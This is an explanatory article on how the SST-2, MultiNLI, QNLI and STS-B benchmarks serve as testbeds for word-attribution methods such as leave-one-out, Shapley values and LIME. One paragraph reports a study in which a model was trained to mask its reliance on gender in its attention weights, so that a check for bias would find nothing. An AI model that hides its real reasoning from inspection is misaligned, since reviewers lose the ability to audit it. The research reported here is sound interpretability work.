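# SST-2, MultiNLI, QNLI and STS-B as testbeds for explanation methods

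## What it means to explain a model's prediction

In language processing, an explanation method is a procedure for identifying which parts of a text led a model to a particular prediction. Researchers test these methods on four English datasets from GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks: SST-2 (is a sentence from a film review positive or negative?), MultiNLI (does one sentence follow from another?), QNLI (does a sentence contain the answer to a question?) and STS-B (how close in meaning are two sentences?). Different methods often explain the same prediction differently, and it is hard to tell which, if any, is right.

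Xie, Vosoughi and Hassanpour (2022), in *Interpretation Quality Score for Measuring the Quality of Interpretability Methods*, give an example from a film review: "a substantial arc of change that doesn't produce any real transformation". Their classifier, built on the language model RoBERTa, labels the sentence negative, as most readers would. Two explanation methods, DeepLIFT and Guided Backpropagation, then give each word a score. DeepLIFT gives "arc" a strong positive score, meaning that the word pushed the output towards "positive", while Guided Backpropagation gives it a strong negative score, meaning that it pushed the output towards "negative".

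Xie and colleagues ran four more methods on the sentence. Input X Gradient gives "arc" a strong positive score, LIME a weaker positive one, Kernel SHAP a weaker negative one, and Integrated Gradients none. The sentence, model and prediction are the same for all six methods, so the disagreement must come from the methods themselves.

### From a sentence to a number

RoBERTa with a sentiment classifier on top is a fine-tuned model, which means its developers trained it in two stages. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes both stages for BERT, which RoBERTa is based on. In the first stage, pretraining, the developers pick 15% of the text at random, blank out most of that portion, and adjust the model until it predicts the missing pieces well from the words on both sides. BERT's training text contained about 3.3 billion words. In the second stage, fine-tuning,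 they add a small classifier, called the "head", and train it on labelled examples of one task, such as review sentences marked positive or negative. Fine-tuning usually changes the pretrained part only a little.

These models are small. BERT has about 100 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), while the large language model Llama 3 has 405 billion. Jurafsky and Martin note that people now more commonly use a language model by prompting it. Much of the explanation research on the four GLUE datasets concerns the older approach of using a small model with a head for each task.

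Before a model processes text, a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, and replaces each with a number from a fixed list. In a tutorial from Stanford, the word "Hugging" becomes two tokens, "Hu" and "gging". Many explanation methods score tokens, so anyone who wants a score for the whole word has to decide how to combine the scores for "Hu" and "gging".

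Hugging Face's *Behind the pipeline*, a lesson from a company that distributes language models and the software to run them, follows a sentence all the way through a model fine-tuned on SST-2. The sentence is "I hate this so much!" It becomes six tokens, with a marker added at each end. The model turns each of these eight items into a list of 768 numbers, and the head boils the result down to two raw scores, one per class: 4.1692 for negative and −3.3464 for positive. These raw scores are logits. They can take any value, so a formula called softmax turns them into probabilities that add up to 1:

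$$p_{\text{negative}} = \frac{e^{4.1692}}{e^{4.1692} + e^{-3.3464}} \approx 0.9995$$

The log-odds of a class are the logarithm of its probability divided by the probability of its absence, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. With two classes the denominators cancel and the log-odds are just one logit minus the other, here 4.1692 + 3.3464, or about 7.5. (With three classes, as in MultiNLI, a class has two rivals and plain subtraction no longer does the job.)

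Probability and log-odds carry the same information, but a word can look important on one scale and trivial on the other. Suppose that removing a word lowers the log-odds by 2.5. If the log-odds started at 7.5, the probability falls from 0.9995 to about 0.993, and the word looks almost irrelevant. If they started at 1, the probability falls from 0.73 to 0.18 and the predicted label changes. Measuring importance by the change in probability can therefore make every word look unimportant when the classifier is very confident.

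A model for STS-B performs regression, which means it outputs one number for how similar two sentences are instead of choosing a class. Xie and colleagues show a pair for which their model predicts 4.3 on a scale from 0 to 5. According to a reply in a Hugging Face forum thread, *How to fine-tune Bert on STS-B task?*, the same software produces one output where a classifier would have several, and training minimises the squared error between the predicted and the true score. This difference matters more for explanations than for the software. Explaining why a classifier predicted "negative" means explaining why it didn't predict "positive", but a score of 4.3 has no such built-in alternative. To measure how far words push the score up or down, someone has to choose a reference score.

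### Scores for words

An attribution gives each word or token in the input a score for how much it contributed to one model output. That output may be a logit, a probability, the log-odds of a class or a similarity score, and the attribution is hard to interpret without knowing which.

For some simple models an attribution takes no more than multiplication. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in an earlier draft of the same textbook, work through a sentiment classifier that counts six features of a review, multiplies each count by a weight, and adds everything up to get the log-odds of "positive". The weights are invented for illustration. For one short film review the sum looks like this:

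| Feature of the review | Value | Weight | Contribution to the log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive words | 3 | 2.5 | +7.5 |
| Negative words | 2 | −5.0 | −10.0 |
| Contains "no" | 1 | −1.2 | −1.2 |
| First- and second-person pronouns | 3 | 0.5 | +1.5 |
| Contains "!" | 0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Logarithm of the length (66 words and punctuation marks) | 4.19 | 0.7 | +2.93 |
| Constant | | | +0.1 |

The total is 0.833, which corresponds to a probability of 0.70, and the classifier labels the review positive. The last column is a complete and correct account of how it got there. Nobody needs to test it, because the column is the computation. (There is a small wrinkle even so. The contributions belong to features, and a word can count towards several. Deleting the two negative words would add 10 to the log-odds, but it would also shorten the review, which takes off about 0.02.)

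A fine-tuned language model has no such column. In BERT and similar models, the list of numbers that represents a token depends on every other token in the sentence, and a dozen or more layers of this mixing lie between the input and the logits. The phrase "a substantial arc of change" could be praise, but the rest of the sentence turns it into a complaint. How much "arc" contributed depends on whether the sentence is compared with the same sentence minus the word, a version with another noun in its place, or a completely blank input. Each comparison measures something different, which may explain some of the disagreement among the six methods, though it doesn't follow that every method measures something correctly.

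### Faithful or only convincing

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish an explanation's plausibility from its faithfulness. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to a human reader, and faithfulness is how well it reflects what the model used to reach its output. An explanation can have either one without the other, so they argue against choosing among six explanations by which one makes most sense.

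In *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP*, Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch (2024) use two extreme cases to distinguish whether an explanation is faithful from whether it is convincing. A printout of all the model's weights is a perfectly faithful explanation, but it convinces no one because no one can read it. If a researcher instead asks people which words they would rely on and presents their answers as the explanation of what the model did, readers will find it entirely convincing, even though the model played no part in producing it.

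A convincing explanation can mislead. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who receives a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes for the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, they write, since an absurd one would at least put the judge on guard.

An explanation can mislead people about how a model makes its predictions. Many people read attention weights, which are numbers inside a model, as a guide to which words it relies on. Lyu and colleagues describe a 2020 study in which Pruthi and colleagues trained a model to keep these weights low on words such as "he" and "she" while it still used gender to make its predictions. Someone who checked the weights for signs of bias would have found nothing wrong.

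An explanation can help people make better decisions while misrepresenting the model's reasons. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with an invented system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the predictions with sensible-looking highlights, and their decisions improve. Yet every highlight is a false claim about which words mattered, and a study that measured only the users' performance would never reveal this.

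An attribution that looks wrong may still be faithful to the model. Suppose an attribution for a sentiment classifier gives the highest scores to "the" and "a", and low ones to "awesome" and "great". Lyu and colleagues point out that either the attribution is unfaithful, or it is faithful and the model really does rely on "the" and "a", perhaps because of some quirk in its training data. Reliance on such words is the kind of fault that people want explanations to uncover, and they will miss it if they reject implausible attributions on sight.

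Jacovi and Goldberg call for measuring faithfulness by degree rather than as a yes-or-no property. They expect that no readable explanation will be fully faithful, since it has to leave out most of what a model computes. They also expect the degree of faithfulness to vary from task to task, so a method might be faithful enough for film-review sentiment but not for question answering. This is one reason to test methods on several datasets, not only the easiest.

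### Why accuracy does not help

Benchmark accuracy is computed by comparing a model's predictions with the labels, so a high score does not show that explanations of those predictions are correct. All six attributions for "arc" belong to the same classifier, and replacing them with random numbers would not change its accuracy.

A model's accuracy does not reveal how it reached its answers. Lyu and colleagues point out that two sorting algorithms can return identical lists for every input yet work on quite different principles. They use this example to reject the assumption, made by some tests of faithfulness, that two models with the same predictions must reason in the same way.

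With language models the gap has practical consequences, because datasets contain shortcuts, features that predict the label without being a valid reason for it. In MultiNLI a model has to decide whether a first sentence entails a second, contradicts it, or does neither. In one pair that Jurafsky and Martin quote, "Tourist Information offices can be very helpful" is followed by "Tourist Information offices are never of any help", and the right label is "contradicts". A model may choose it by comparing the two sentences, or it may have learned that "never" in the second sentence tends to go with contradiction and ignore the first sentence completely. The answer is scored as correct either way. According to Lyu and colleagues, Poliak and colleagues found in 2018 that models which see only the second sentence still do decently on datasets of this kind.

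In this example, an attribution that gives "never" the highest score would be faithful to the model with the shortcut. It would also look sensible to a reader, who would wrongly assume that the model had compared "never of any help" with "very helpful".

### The missing answer

Each example in SST-2 consists of a sentence and a label, and the label is used to check whether a classifier's prediction is right. The example doesn't show which words the classifier used, and no larger or more careful dataset could, because those words differ from one model to the next. A person can mark the words that justify the label, which researchers call a human rationale, but the marks are evidence about the sentence or the person rather than the classifier.

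Anyone with a copy of the model can print every parameter and intermediate value, but people cannot understand the printout, which is why they want an explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, since if they understood the model well enough to judge, they would not need the explanation. They also argue against using the dataset's labels in tests of faithfulness, because a method has to explain a model's mistakes as faithfully as its correct predictions.

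Researchers usually don't know which words a model relied on, so tests of faithfulness need a substitute for that information. Research on these datasets uses three. The first is to delete the words that an attribution ranks highest, run the model again, and take a large change in the output as a sign that the ranking was right. The second is to ask people which words justify the label and check how far the attribution agrees, although Lyu and colleagues argue that such agreement measures only plausibility. The third is to build a model whose decisive words are known beforehand, for example by planting a word in the training data that gives away the label and that the model must use to do well, and check whether the attribution identifies those words.

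## What the four benchmarks measure and why explanation research uses them

Deleting words, consulting human rationales and planting a giveaway word all require a trained model and sentences to run it on. Explanation researchers often take both from GLUE, although it was designed to compare models across many tasks and to favor those that can transfer knowledge between them. *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) combines nine English tasks, all based on existing datasets that researchers already regarded as challenging. Its website scores a model's predictions on each task and averages the results.

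Their description of the four tasks comes to this:

| Task | What the model reads | What it has to output | Training examples | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | A sentence from a film review | Positive or negative | 67,000 | Accuracy |
| MultiNLI | Two sentences | Entailment, contradiction or neutral | 393,000 | Accuracy |
| QNLI | A question and a sentence from Wikipedia | Whether the sentence contains the answer | 105,000 | Accuracy |
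| STS-B | Two sentences | A similarity score from 1 to 5 | 7,000 | Correlation with human scores |

Three entries in this table can mislead. The SST-2 training set does not consist of 67,000 sentences, the STS-B training set has fewer than 6,000 pairs, and the STS-B scale starts at 0.

### SST-2

SST-2 is built from a collection that Pang and Lee published in 2005, which contains 10,662 excerpts from Rotten Tomatoes reviews, half of them positive and half negative. Each excerpt's label came from the longer review and reflected the critic's overall intention.

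Socher, Perelygin and colleagues (2013), in *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank*, relabelled the excerpts according to how readers perceived them. They first ran a parser, a program that divides a sentence into grammatical phrases and those into smaller ones, down to single words. The parser split about 1,100 of the excerpts into several sentences, giving 11,855 sentences in total, and produced 215,154 distinct phrases. Three people then rated each phrase on a 25-position slider from "very negative" to "very positive". The slider started at neutral, and the phrases appeared in random order so that the surrounding text would not influence the ratings.

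The researchers wanted phrase labels because they were studying how the sentiment of a sentence arises from its parts. One of their examples is "This film doesn't care about cleverness, wit or any other kind of intelligent humor". Here "intelligent humor" is positive but the whole sentence is negative. A classifier that only adds up the sentiment of the words will probably get it wrong. An attribution for a better classifier could still correctly give "intelligent" a positive score, provided that "doesn't" has a larger negative effect.

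Most judges left the slider at one of five positions, so Socher and colleagues reduced the scale to five classes. SST-2 is the two-class version, which drops the neutral sentences and merges the two negative classes into one and the two positive classes into one. According to Potts's Stanford lecture slides, *Supervised sentiment analysis*, the treebank has 8,544 training sentences, of which 1,624 are neutral. That leaves 3,310 negative and 3,610 positive sentences, or 6,920 in all.

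The SST-2 training examples in GLUE cannot all be full sentences, because there are about 67,000 of them and the source treebank has only 11,855 sentences. The documentation is confusing about this. Wang and colleagues write that they use "only sentence-level labels". The dataset card for Hugging Face's *Stanford Sentiment Treebank v2* lists 67,349 training examples and describes each one as a complete sentence, but the example it prints is the phrase "hide new secretions from the parental units". PyTorch's *Source code for torchtext.datasets.sst2*, which downloads the file from GLUE's archive, lists the same number of lines.

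The larger SST-2 training set contains whole sentences as well as phrases cut out of them, and each phrase has its own label. Anyone can see this in the first 100 training examples of another copy of the dataset at Hugging Face. Four of them are single words: "heroes", "sharply", "disappointments" and "generates". Another is a full sentence recommending "karen black , who camps up a storm as a fringe feminist conspiracy theorist", labeled "positive". The phrase "as a fringe feminist conspiracy theorist" appears on its own 26 rows later, labeled "negative".

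If a paper reports about 6,900 SST-2 examples, it trained only on whole sentences. *Are Interpretations Fairly Evaluated?* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2020), a comparison of explanation methods, did this, and the dataset entry *SST2, IMDB, Rotten Tomatoes* (Sanyal and Ren, 2024) gives the same count. Another copy, Hugging Face's *Stanford Sentiment Treebank*, carries a warning that its training data is at sentence level, not phrase level, so its maintainers evidently expected users to confuse the two.

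Training on full sentences and training on phrases are both legitimate. Potts lists either one, or a mixture, as options for training, while the validation and test sets contain only full sentences. *Learning to Embed Sentences Using Attentive Recursive Trees* (2018) also uses all phrases for training and only full sentences for evaluation. The two versions of SST-2 therefore share the same 872 validation sentences and 1,821 test sentences, and a reader can tell them apart only by the size of the training set.

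(How the larger version arrived at exactly 67,349 is less clear. Potts counts 318,582 phrases in the training sentences if every repetition counts. GLUE's creators probably removed the neutral phrases and the duplicates, but neither their paper nor the dataset cards give a rule.)

The difference matters for explanation research because two teams can both claim to explain "BERT on SST-2" when one model was trained only on whole sentences and the other on tens of thousands of fragments. The second model may react differently when a test deletes words. Because it was trained on "heroes" alone as a positive example, it may also respond to that word whatever surrounds it.

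The phrase labels give a sentiment for every part of a sentence, but they cannot be used to check whether attributions are correct because, like human rationales, they reflect how people read the sentence rather than how the classifier reaches its prediction.

### MultiNLI

In a MultiNLI pair, the first sentence is the premise and the second is the hypothesis. The label is "neutral" when the premise neither entails nor contradicts the hypothesis. For example, the premise "I am a lacto-vegetarian" and the hypothesis "I enjoy eating cheese too much to abstain from dairy" are labeled "neutral" because lacto-vegetarians eat dairy products, but the speaker may not enjoy cheese.

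Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, built MultiNLI by taking premises from existing texts and paying crowdworkers to write the hypotheses. For each premise, a worker wrote one sentence that was definitely correct given the premise (entailment), one that might be correct (neutral) and one that was definitely incorrect (contradiction). The raw data therefore has equal numbers of each class, and all three hypotheses for a premise come from one person who knew which label each was for. Habits in how people carry out such instructions are a source of shortcuts.

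The premises come from ten genres of American English:

- five that appear in the training data: fiction, government documents, articles from the magazine *Slate*, telephone conversations and travel guides;
- five that appear only in the validation and test data: the report of the 9/11 Commission, face-to-face conversations, fundraising letters, non-fiction books from Oxford University Press, and short posts about linguistics from *Verbatim*.

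Researchers call test examples from the first five genres "matched" and those from the other five "mismatched". A large drop from matched to mismatched accuracy would suggest that a model had learned the style of its training texts along with the task. The best of the three models Williams and colleagues trained scored 72.3% on matched examples and 72.1% on mismatched ones. Always choosing the most common label would have scored about 36%. The division also lets explanation researchers keep the task fixed while checking whether a method behaves the same on unfamiliar kinds of text.

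MultiNLI has 392,702 training pairs, 20,000 validation pairs and 20,000 test pairs. Four workers labelled each validation and test pair without seeing the writer's label, and the majority of the five labels became the official one. All five labels agreed on 58.2% of these pairs, and the majority overruled the writer on 5.6%. No label had three votes on 1.8% of the pairs, so standard evaluations leave those out.

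Nobody checked the training pairs this way, so their labels are the ones the writers intended. If the training pairs resemble the checked ones, about 7% of them (the 5.6% and the 1.8% together) have labels that most readers would not have chosen, and a model trained on the data has learned from these pairs too.

MultiNLI inputs are longer than those in SST-2. Premises average 22.3 words and the longest has 401, while no hypothesis exceeds 70. Many premises from telephone calls are not grammatical sentences, because speakers interrupt themselves. An attribution method has to divide its scores between a premise taken from an existing source and a usually shorter hypothesis written for the dataset.

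### QNLI

QNLI is adapted from SQuAD, an older dataset in which people wrote questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. In SQuAD, the model is given a whole paragraph and has to pick out the words that answer the question. Wang and colleagues turned this into a yes-or-no decision about whether a single sentence contains the answer.

An invented paragraph shows how the conversion works. Take the question "When did the library open to the public?" and a paragraph with three sentences:

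1. "A merchant paid for the building."
2. "The library opened its doors to readers in 1911."
3. "The library closed to the public during the war."

The first step is to pair the question with each sentence in the paragraph, which gives three pairs here. The pair with sentence 2 gets the label for "contains the answer", and the other two get the opposite label.

Next, a filter removes pairs in which the question and the sentence share few words, including the one about the merchant. Without the filter, a model could reject many sentences just because they were off topic.

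The last step balances the dataset. Wang and colleagues measured how similar each sentence was to the question by representing each word as a list of numbers, averaging the lists over each text and comparing the averages. They selected every pair in which the most similar sentence was not the one with the answer, and an equal number in which the answer sentence was the most similar but another sentence came a close second. The example is probably of the first kind, because sentence 3 shares "the library" and "to the public" with the question and sentence 2 shares less. A model that relied on shared words would tend to favor sentence 3, which is about the library's closure.

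The conversion was meant to stop word overlap from being a reliable cue. It also removed the need to locate the answer and the assumption that an answer is present. For testing attributions, this means that the label "contains the answer" does not identify the words that answer the question. A reader would expect a good attribution to favour "1911" in sentence 2 and perhaps "When" in the question, but a classifier can get the label right without giving these words special weight.

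Wang and colleagues explain in a footnote that an artifact in the first release of QNLI allowed a model to solve an easier task than the one they had described, and that they had since released a corrected version. They do not describe the artifact. Scores from the first release are not comparable with later ones, and an explanation of a model trained on it may show how the model solved the easier task. *Layer-Aware Influence for Online Data Valuation Estimation* (2025) gives the figures in current use, 104,743 training pairs and 5,463 validation pairs. The two classes are equally common, so guessing scores about 50%.

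### STS-B

Cer, Diab and colleagues (2017), in *SemEval-2017 Task 1*, introduced STS-B as a selection from the English data of a research competition held every year from 2012 to 2017. Human raters in the competition followed a scale from 0 to 5 with a definition for every step:

| Score | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | The same meaning | "The bird is bathing in the sink" and "Birdie is washing itself in the water basin" |
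| 4 | Mostly equivalent, with differences in unimportant details | "Two boys on a couch are playing video games" and "Two boys are playing a video game" |
| 3 | Roughly equivalent, but important information differs or is missing | "John said he is considered a witness but not a suspect" and "'He is not a suspect anymore.' John said" |
| 2 | Not equivalent, but with some details in common | "They flew out of the nest in groups" and "They flew into the nest together" |
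| 1 | Not equivalent, but on the same topic | "The woman is playing the violin" and "The young lady enjoys listening to the guitar" |
| 0 | Nothing in common | "The black dog is running through the snow" and "A race car driver is driving his car through the mud" |

The GLUE paper gives the STS-B scale as 1 to 5 instead of 0 to 5, and later papers, including *SqueezeBERT* (2020), have copied the figure. An explanation of a similarity score needs a reference score to measure from, and the bottom of the scale is an obvious candidate. A researcher who believes the scale starts at 1 would choose "on the same topic" as the reference when they intended "nothing in common".

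The GLUE paper also gives the wrong size for STS-B. Cer and colleagues list 5,749 pairs for training, 1,500 for validation and 1,379 for testing. GLUE's figure of 7,000 training pairs looks like the sum of the training and validation sets (7,249). About half of the pairs come from news, 38% from image and video captions, and the rest from online forums.

A pair's official score is an average, so it need not be a whole number. Cer and colleagues report that the organisers averaged five crowdworkers' ratings for each pair collected in 2017. Only 250 of the 8,628 pairs in STS-B come from that collection, so the number of ratings behind the older scores may differ.

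Some of the 2017 pairs show that the task can depend heavily on word order and small words. People rated the similarity of "A man is carrying a canoe with a dog" and "A dog is carrying a man in a canoe" at 1.8 on average. Five of the best systems in the competition gave the pair scores from 3.2 to 5.0, presumably because the sentences contain almost the same words. For two captions that differed mainly in whether a girl in the water was "with" or "without" goggles and a swimming cap, the human average was 3.0, and four of those five systems gave at least 4.0. Much stronger models have followed, but the pairs remain useful for explanation research because it is easy to see what a model must have overlooked to get them wrong.

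The metric is correlation, which measures whether the model's scores rise and fall with the human ones. If $x_i$ is the model's score for pair $i$, $y_i$ is the human score, and $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ are the averages over all pairs, the Pearson correlation is

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (y_i-\bar{y})^2}}$$

The Pearson correlation for STS-B reaches 1 when the model's scores and the human scores lie on a rising straight line. The Spearman correlation applies the same formula to ranks, so it measures only how well the model orders the sentence pairs. GLUE reports both, and the leaderboard uses their average.

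A model's scores can correlate highly with human ratings and still be wrong. Suppose a model outputs 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 for three pairs that people rated 1, 2.5 and 4.5. Its correlation is a perfect 1, although every score is far too low. Cer and colleagues found that some systems in the 2017 competition used a range of roughly 0 to 1, while others used the full range of 0 to 5. If deleting a word lowers the output by 0.1, the effect is substantial on the first scale but negligible on the second. Two STS-B models with identical benchmark results can therefore produce attributions of quite different sizes, so researchers need to put the outputs on a common scale before comparing them.

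### Why explanation researchers choose these tasks

The most practical reason is the amount of computation required. Many explanation methods run the model repeatedly on altered versions of the same input, and the number of possible alterations grows quickly with length. The SST-2 sentences that Liu and colleagues used have 19 words on average. For a sentence of that length, deleting each word in turn takes 19 extra runs. Trying every combination of present and absent words takes $2^{19}$, or 524,288, which is a lot for one sentence but still possible with a small model. In the same study, articles from AG News, a news topic dataset, average 41 words, and trying every combination would take about 2.2 trillion runs.

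In practice nobody tries every combination on a whole test set, but short inputs also help methods that need less computation. Liu and colleagues compared six methods on a random sample of 300 test sentences. One method, SmoothGrad, repeats its calculation 20 times for each sentence and averages the results, so it alone required 6,000 calculations per model. Inputs can also be too short. They discarded texts of fewer than five words because their tests involved erasing words, and many of the fragments in the larger SST-2 training set would have fallen below that limit.

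A second reason to use these benchmarks is that trained models are already available. Developers publish versions of BERT and similar models fine-tuned for these tasks, including the classifier that produced the two logits for "I hate this so much!" When two teams explain the same published model, differences between their attributions cannot come from the model. This is harder to rule out when each team trains its own, since two models with equal accuracy may rely on different words. Liu and colleagues, however, trained their own. Readers of such a paper need to know at least the size of the training set and the model's accuracy.

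The four tasks also differ in ways that help researchers investigate why a method fails. SST-2 has one sentence and two classes. QNLI also has two classes but adds a second text, so the evidence may lie in the relation between a word in the question and a word in the answer. MultiNLI adds a third class, so a researcher explaining a prediction of "contradiction" has to decide whether to contrast it with "entailment", "neutral" or both. STS-B has a similarity score instead of classes. If a method works on SST-2 and fails on QNLI, a researcher has reason to suspect that the second text is the difficulty, although the two datasets also differ in subject, length and how people produced them.

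Researchers have not used these tasks equally. Liu and colleagues chose single-text classification because earlier studies had done so, and left question answering and natural language inference to future work. A claim that a method is faithful "on GLUE" may therefore be based only on SST-2.

Finally, models do well on these tasks. Liu and colleagues' BERT classifier labelled 90.7% of the SST-2 test sentences correctly. An explanation can be faithful to a model that is always wrong, but people mostly want explanations of models they might use, and a classifier that has learned little may respond to words in ways that do not show how a competent one would. Good performance at least shows that the input affects the output in some systematic way.

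### A benchmark that became too easy

This last advantage is why GLUE lost its original role. In 2018 the best model that Wang and colleagues tested averaged 70.0 over the nine tasks. By early July 2019 the best average was 88.4, above the 87.1 scored by non-expert humans. *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019), a paper by several of GLUE's creators, concluded that the benchmark was no longer suitable for measuring progress and proposed a harder one. The new benchmark kept only the two GLUE tasks that its creators considered hardest, dropping SST-2, MultiNLI, QNLI and STS-B.

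A benchmark stops being useful for measuring progress when all models score near the top, but this doesn't directly affect experiments on explanation, which hold the model fixed and compare methods. For example, Xie and colleagues published the disagreement between DeepLIFT and Guided Backpropagation over "arc" in 2022, three years after GLUE stopped separating the best models.

Saturation causes some difficulties for explanation research. It leaves few mistakes to study, and mistakes are often the predictions people most want explained. A classifier with 90.7% accuracy makes about 170 errors on the 1,821 test sentences. At 97%, a figure chosen for illustration, it would make about 55, and only 26 on the 872 validation sentences. With so few cases, chance can easily change the result of a comparison between methods. Strong classifiers also tend to be confident, so removing one word hardly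 changes the probability they assign.

High scores can also make models look more capable than they are. GLUE includes a small diagnostic set of entailment problems, which experts wrote to test skills such as handling double negation and which developers run their MultiNLI classifiers on. In 2019, people scored 0.80 on these problems, on a measure where 1 is perfect. The models reached 0.42 and did no better than chance, or worse, on some kinds of problem. So a model could do well on MultiNLI and still lack much of what the task was supposed to require.

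Researchers kept using the datasets after the leaderboard was no longer of much interest. In February 2025, *EmbBERT* reported results on the GLUE tasks, including all four discussed here, for a language model designed to fit into 2 megabytes of memory. A model that small still has room to improve on them. That October, *Layer-Aware Influence for Online Data Valuation Estimation* used SST-2 and QNLI to study data valuation, which estimates how much each training example contributes to a model. Data valuation is related to attribution, but it scores training examples instead of words.

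GLUE keeps its test labels private, so most such papers have to work around this. *EmbBERT* used the validation set as its test set for this reason, as earlier papers had done. Tests of faithfulness depend less on the hidden labels. A researcher can measure how much the output changes when a word is removed without knowing the correct answer, and so could also use GLUE's unlabelled test sentences. Labels are needed to report the model's accuracy, or to find out whether a method explains the model's mistakes as faithfully as its successes.

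## How attribution methods score the words of a sentence

Scoring the words of a sentence requires deciding what it means for a word to contribute to the output. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, surveyed the scoring methods and concluded that all of them rely on assumptions. They trace many disagreements between methods to choices that users rarely see, such as what replaces a missing word.

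A two-word review is enough to produce a disagreement. Suppose that a sentiment classifier gives these log-odds of "positive" (the numbers are invented):

| Input | Log-odds of "positive" |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 |
| "not" | −0.5 |
| "good" | 2 |
| "not good" | −1.5 |

This classifier handles negation well. It treats "good" as praise and "not good" as a complaint. In the formulas below, $f(x)$ is the log-odds for an input $x$.

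### Removing one word at a time

The simplest method is leave-one-out, also known as erasure or occlusion. Remove a word, run the model again, and subtract the new output from the old one:

$$a_i = f(x) - f(x \setminus i)$$

Here $x \setminus i$ is the sentence without word $i$. Without "not", the log-odds rise from −1.5 to 2, so "not" scores −1.5 − 2 = −3.5. Without "good", they rise to −0.5, so "good" scores −1.5 + 0.5 = −1.0. By this measure, both words pushed the output towards "negative".

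Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, erased words from sentences in the treebank that SST-2 comes from and measured the effect on the log-probability of the correct label. In their tables, a negative score means that the model does better without the word. "Skip" has one of the lowest scores in "skip work to see it at the first opportunity", which is praise, apparently because the word pushed their recurrent network toward a negative label. *AISA* (2026), which describes a safety assistant for highway construction, still uses this method, but compares the probability of the predicted class with and without the word.

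Leave-one-out runs the model once on the full sentence and once more for each word. The result depends most on what replaces the missing word. Deleting "not" from "the film is not good" leaves a fluent sentence. Replacing it with BERT's mask token, which BERT learned to fill in during pretraining, still signals that some word stood before "good". In *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) set the missing input to zero instead. They also point out that the result depends heavily on how much is removed at a time. In the two-word review, the separate scores add up to −4.5, but removing both words together gives a difference of only −1.5.

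### Averaging over every order

Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide the total difference among the words. Start with an empty input, add the words one by one, credit each word with the change it causes when it arrives, and average over all possible orders. The review has two orders:

- If "not" comes first, it changes the log-odds by −0.5, and "good" then changes them by −1.0.
- If "good" comes first, it changes the log-odds by +2, and "not" then changes them by −3.5.

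The averages are −2.0 for "not" and 0.5 for "good", which add up to −1.5. For a sentence with a set $N$ of $n$ words, the general formula is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\bigr]$$

where $S$ is a set of words already present, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly those words come before word $i$.

The score for "good" changes sign because leave-one-out measures the word's effect only when "not" is present, where it makes the review more negative. Shapley values give half the weight to the case in which "good" is added before "not" and makes the review more positive.

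Both scores are correct. The score of −1.0 comes from deleting only "good" from the review and measuring how the prediction changes. The score of 0.5 is the word's share of the difference in output between the full review and an empty one, when all orders of adding the words count equally. The first is useful for finding which deletion would change the label, and the second for dividing the whole output among the words. The positive score doesn't mean that the classifier missed the negation, because a single number can't represent both that "good" is praise on its own and that it completes a complaint after "not".

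Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, give a mathematical argument for Shapley values. They show that among methods that explain an output as a sum of word scores, only this one has three properties:

- The scores, together with the output for the empty input, add up to the output for the full sentence.
- A word that is missing from the sentence scores zero.
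- If the model changes so that a word contributes as much as before or more in every context, its score does not fall.

The proof settles which method to use only for someone who needs all three properties. Leave-one-out lacks the first, but a developer looking for the deletion that flips a label doesn't need that property. Sarpong and Commey similarly call the question of which method is correct "usually ill-posed".

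Exact Shapley values require the model's output for every combination of present and absent words, which takes $2^n$ runs for $n$ words, or 524,288 for a 19-word sentence. The most important choice is again how to represent an absent word. A method can use a fixed replacement, such as the mask marker, or average the output over words that might plausibly appear there. Suppose averaging changes the log-odds for "not" alone from −0.5 to −1.2, because complaints often begin with "not", and leaves the other three outputs unchanged. The Shapley values then become −2.35 and 0.85, although the model and the review are the same.

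### Fitting a simple model to damaged sentences

LIME approximates the classifier with a simple model that is easy to read, and only has to be right for variations of one sentence. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced it. According to Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, the standard software for text worked as follows:

1. Pick at random how many distinct words to remove, from one to all of them, then pick which ones. Delete every occurrence of each chosen word.
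2. Run the classifier on the damaged sentence and record the output, normally the probability of a class.
3. Repeat until there are 5,000 damaged sentences.
4. Give each one a weight that is larger the fewer words it has lost.
5. Fit a linear model that predicts the recorded outputs from which words are present. The coefficient of each word is its score.

In symbols, LIME looks for the coefficients $\beta$ that minimise

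$$\sum_{k} \pi_k \Bigl(f(x_k) - \beta_0 - \sum_i \beta_i z_{ki}\Bigr)^2, \qquad \pi_k = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\bigl(1-\sqrt{1-s_k/d}\bigr)^2}{2\nu^2}\right)$$

where $z_{ki}$ is 1 if word $i$ is present in the damaged sentence $x_k$ and 0 if it is not, $s_k$ is the number of distinct words removed out of $d$, and $\nu$ is the bandwidth. (The software adds a small penalty on large coefficients, which hardly matters with 5,000 samples and a few dozen words.)

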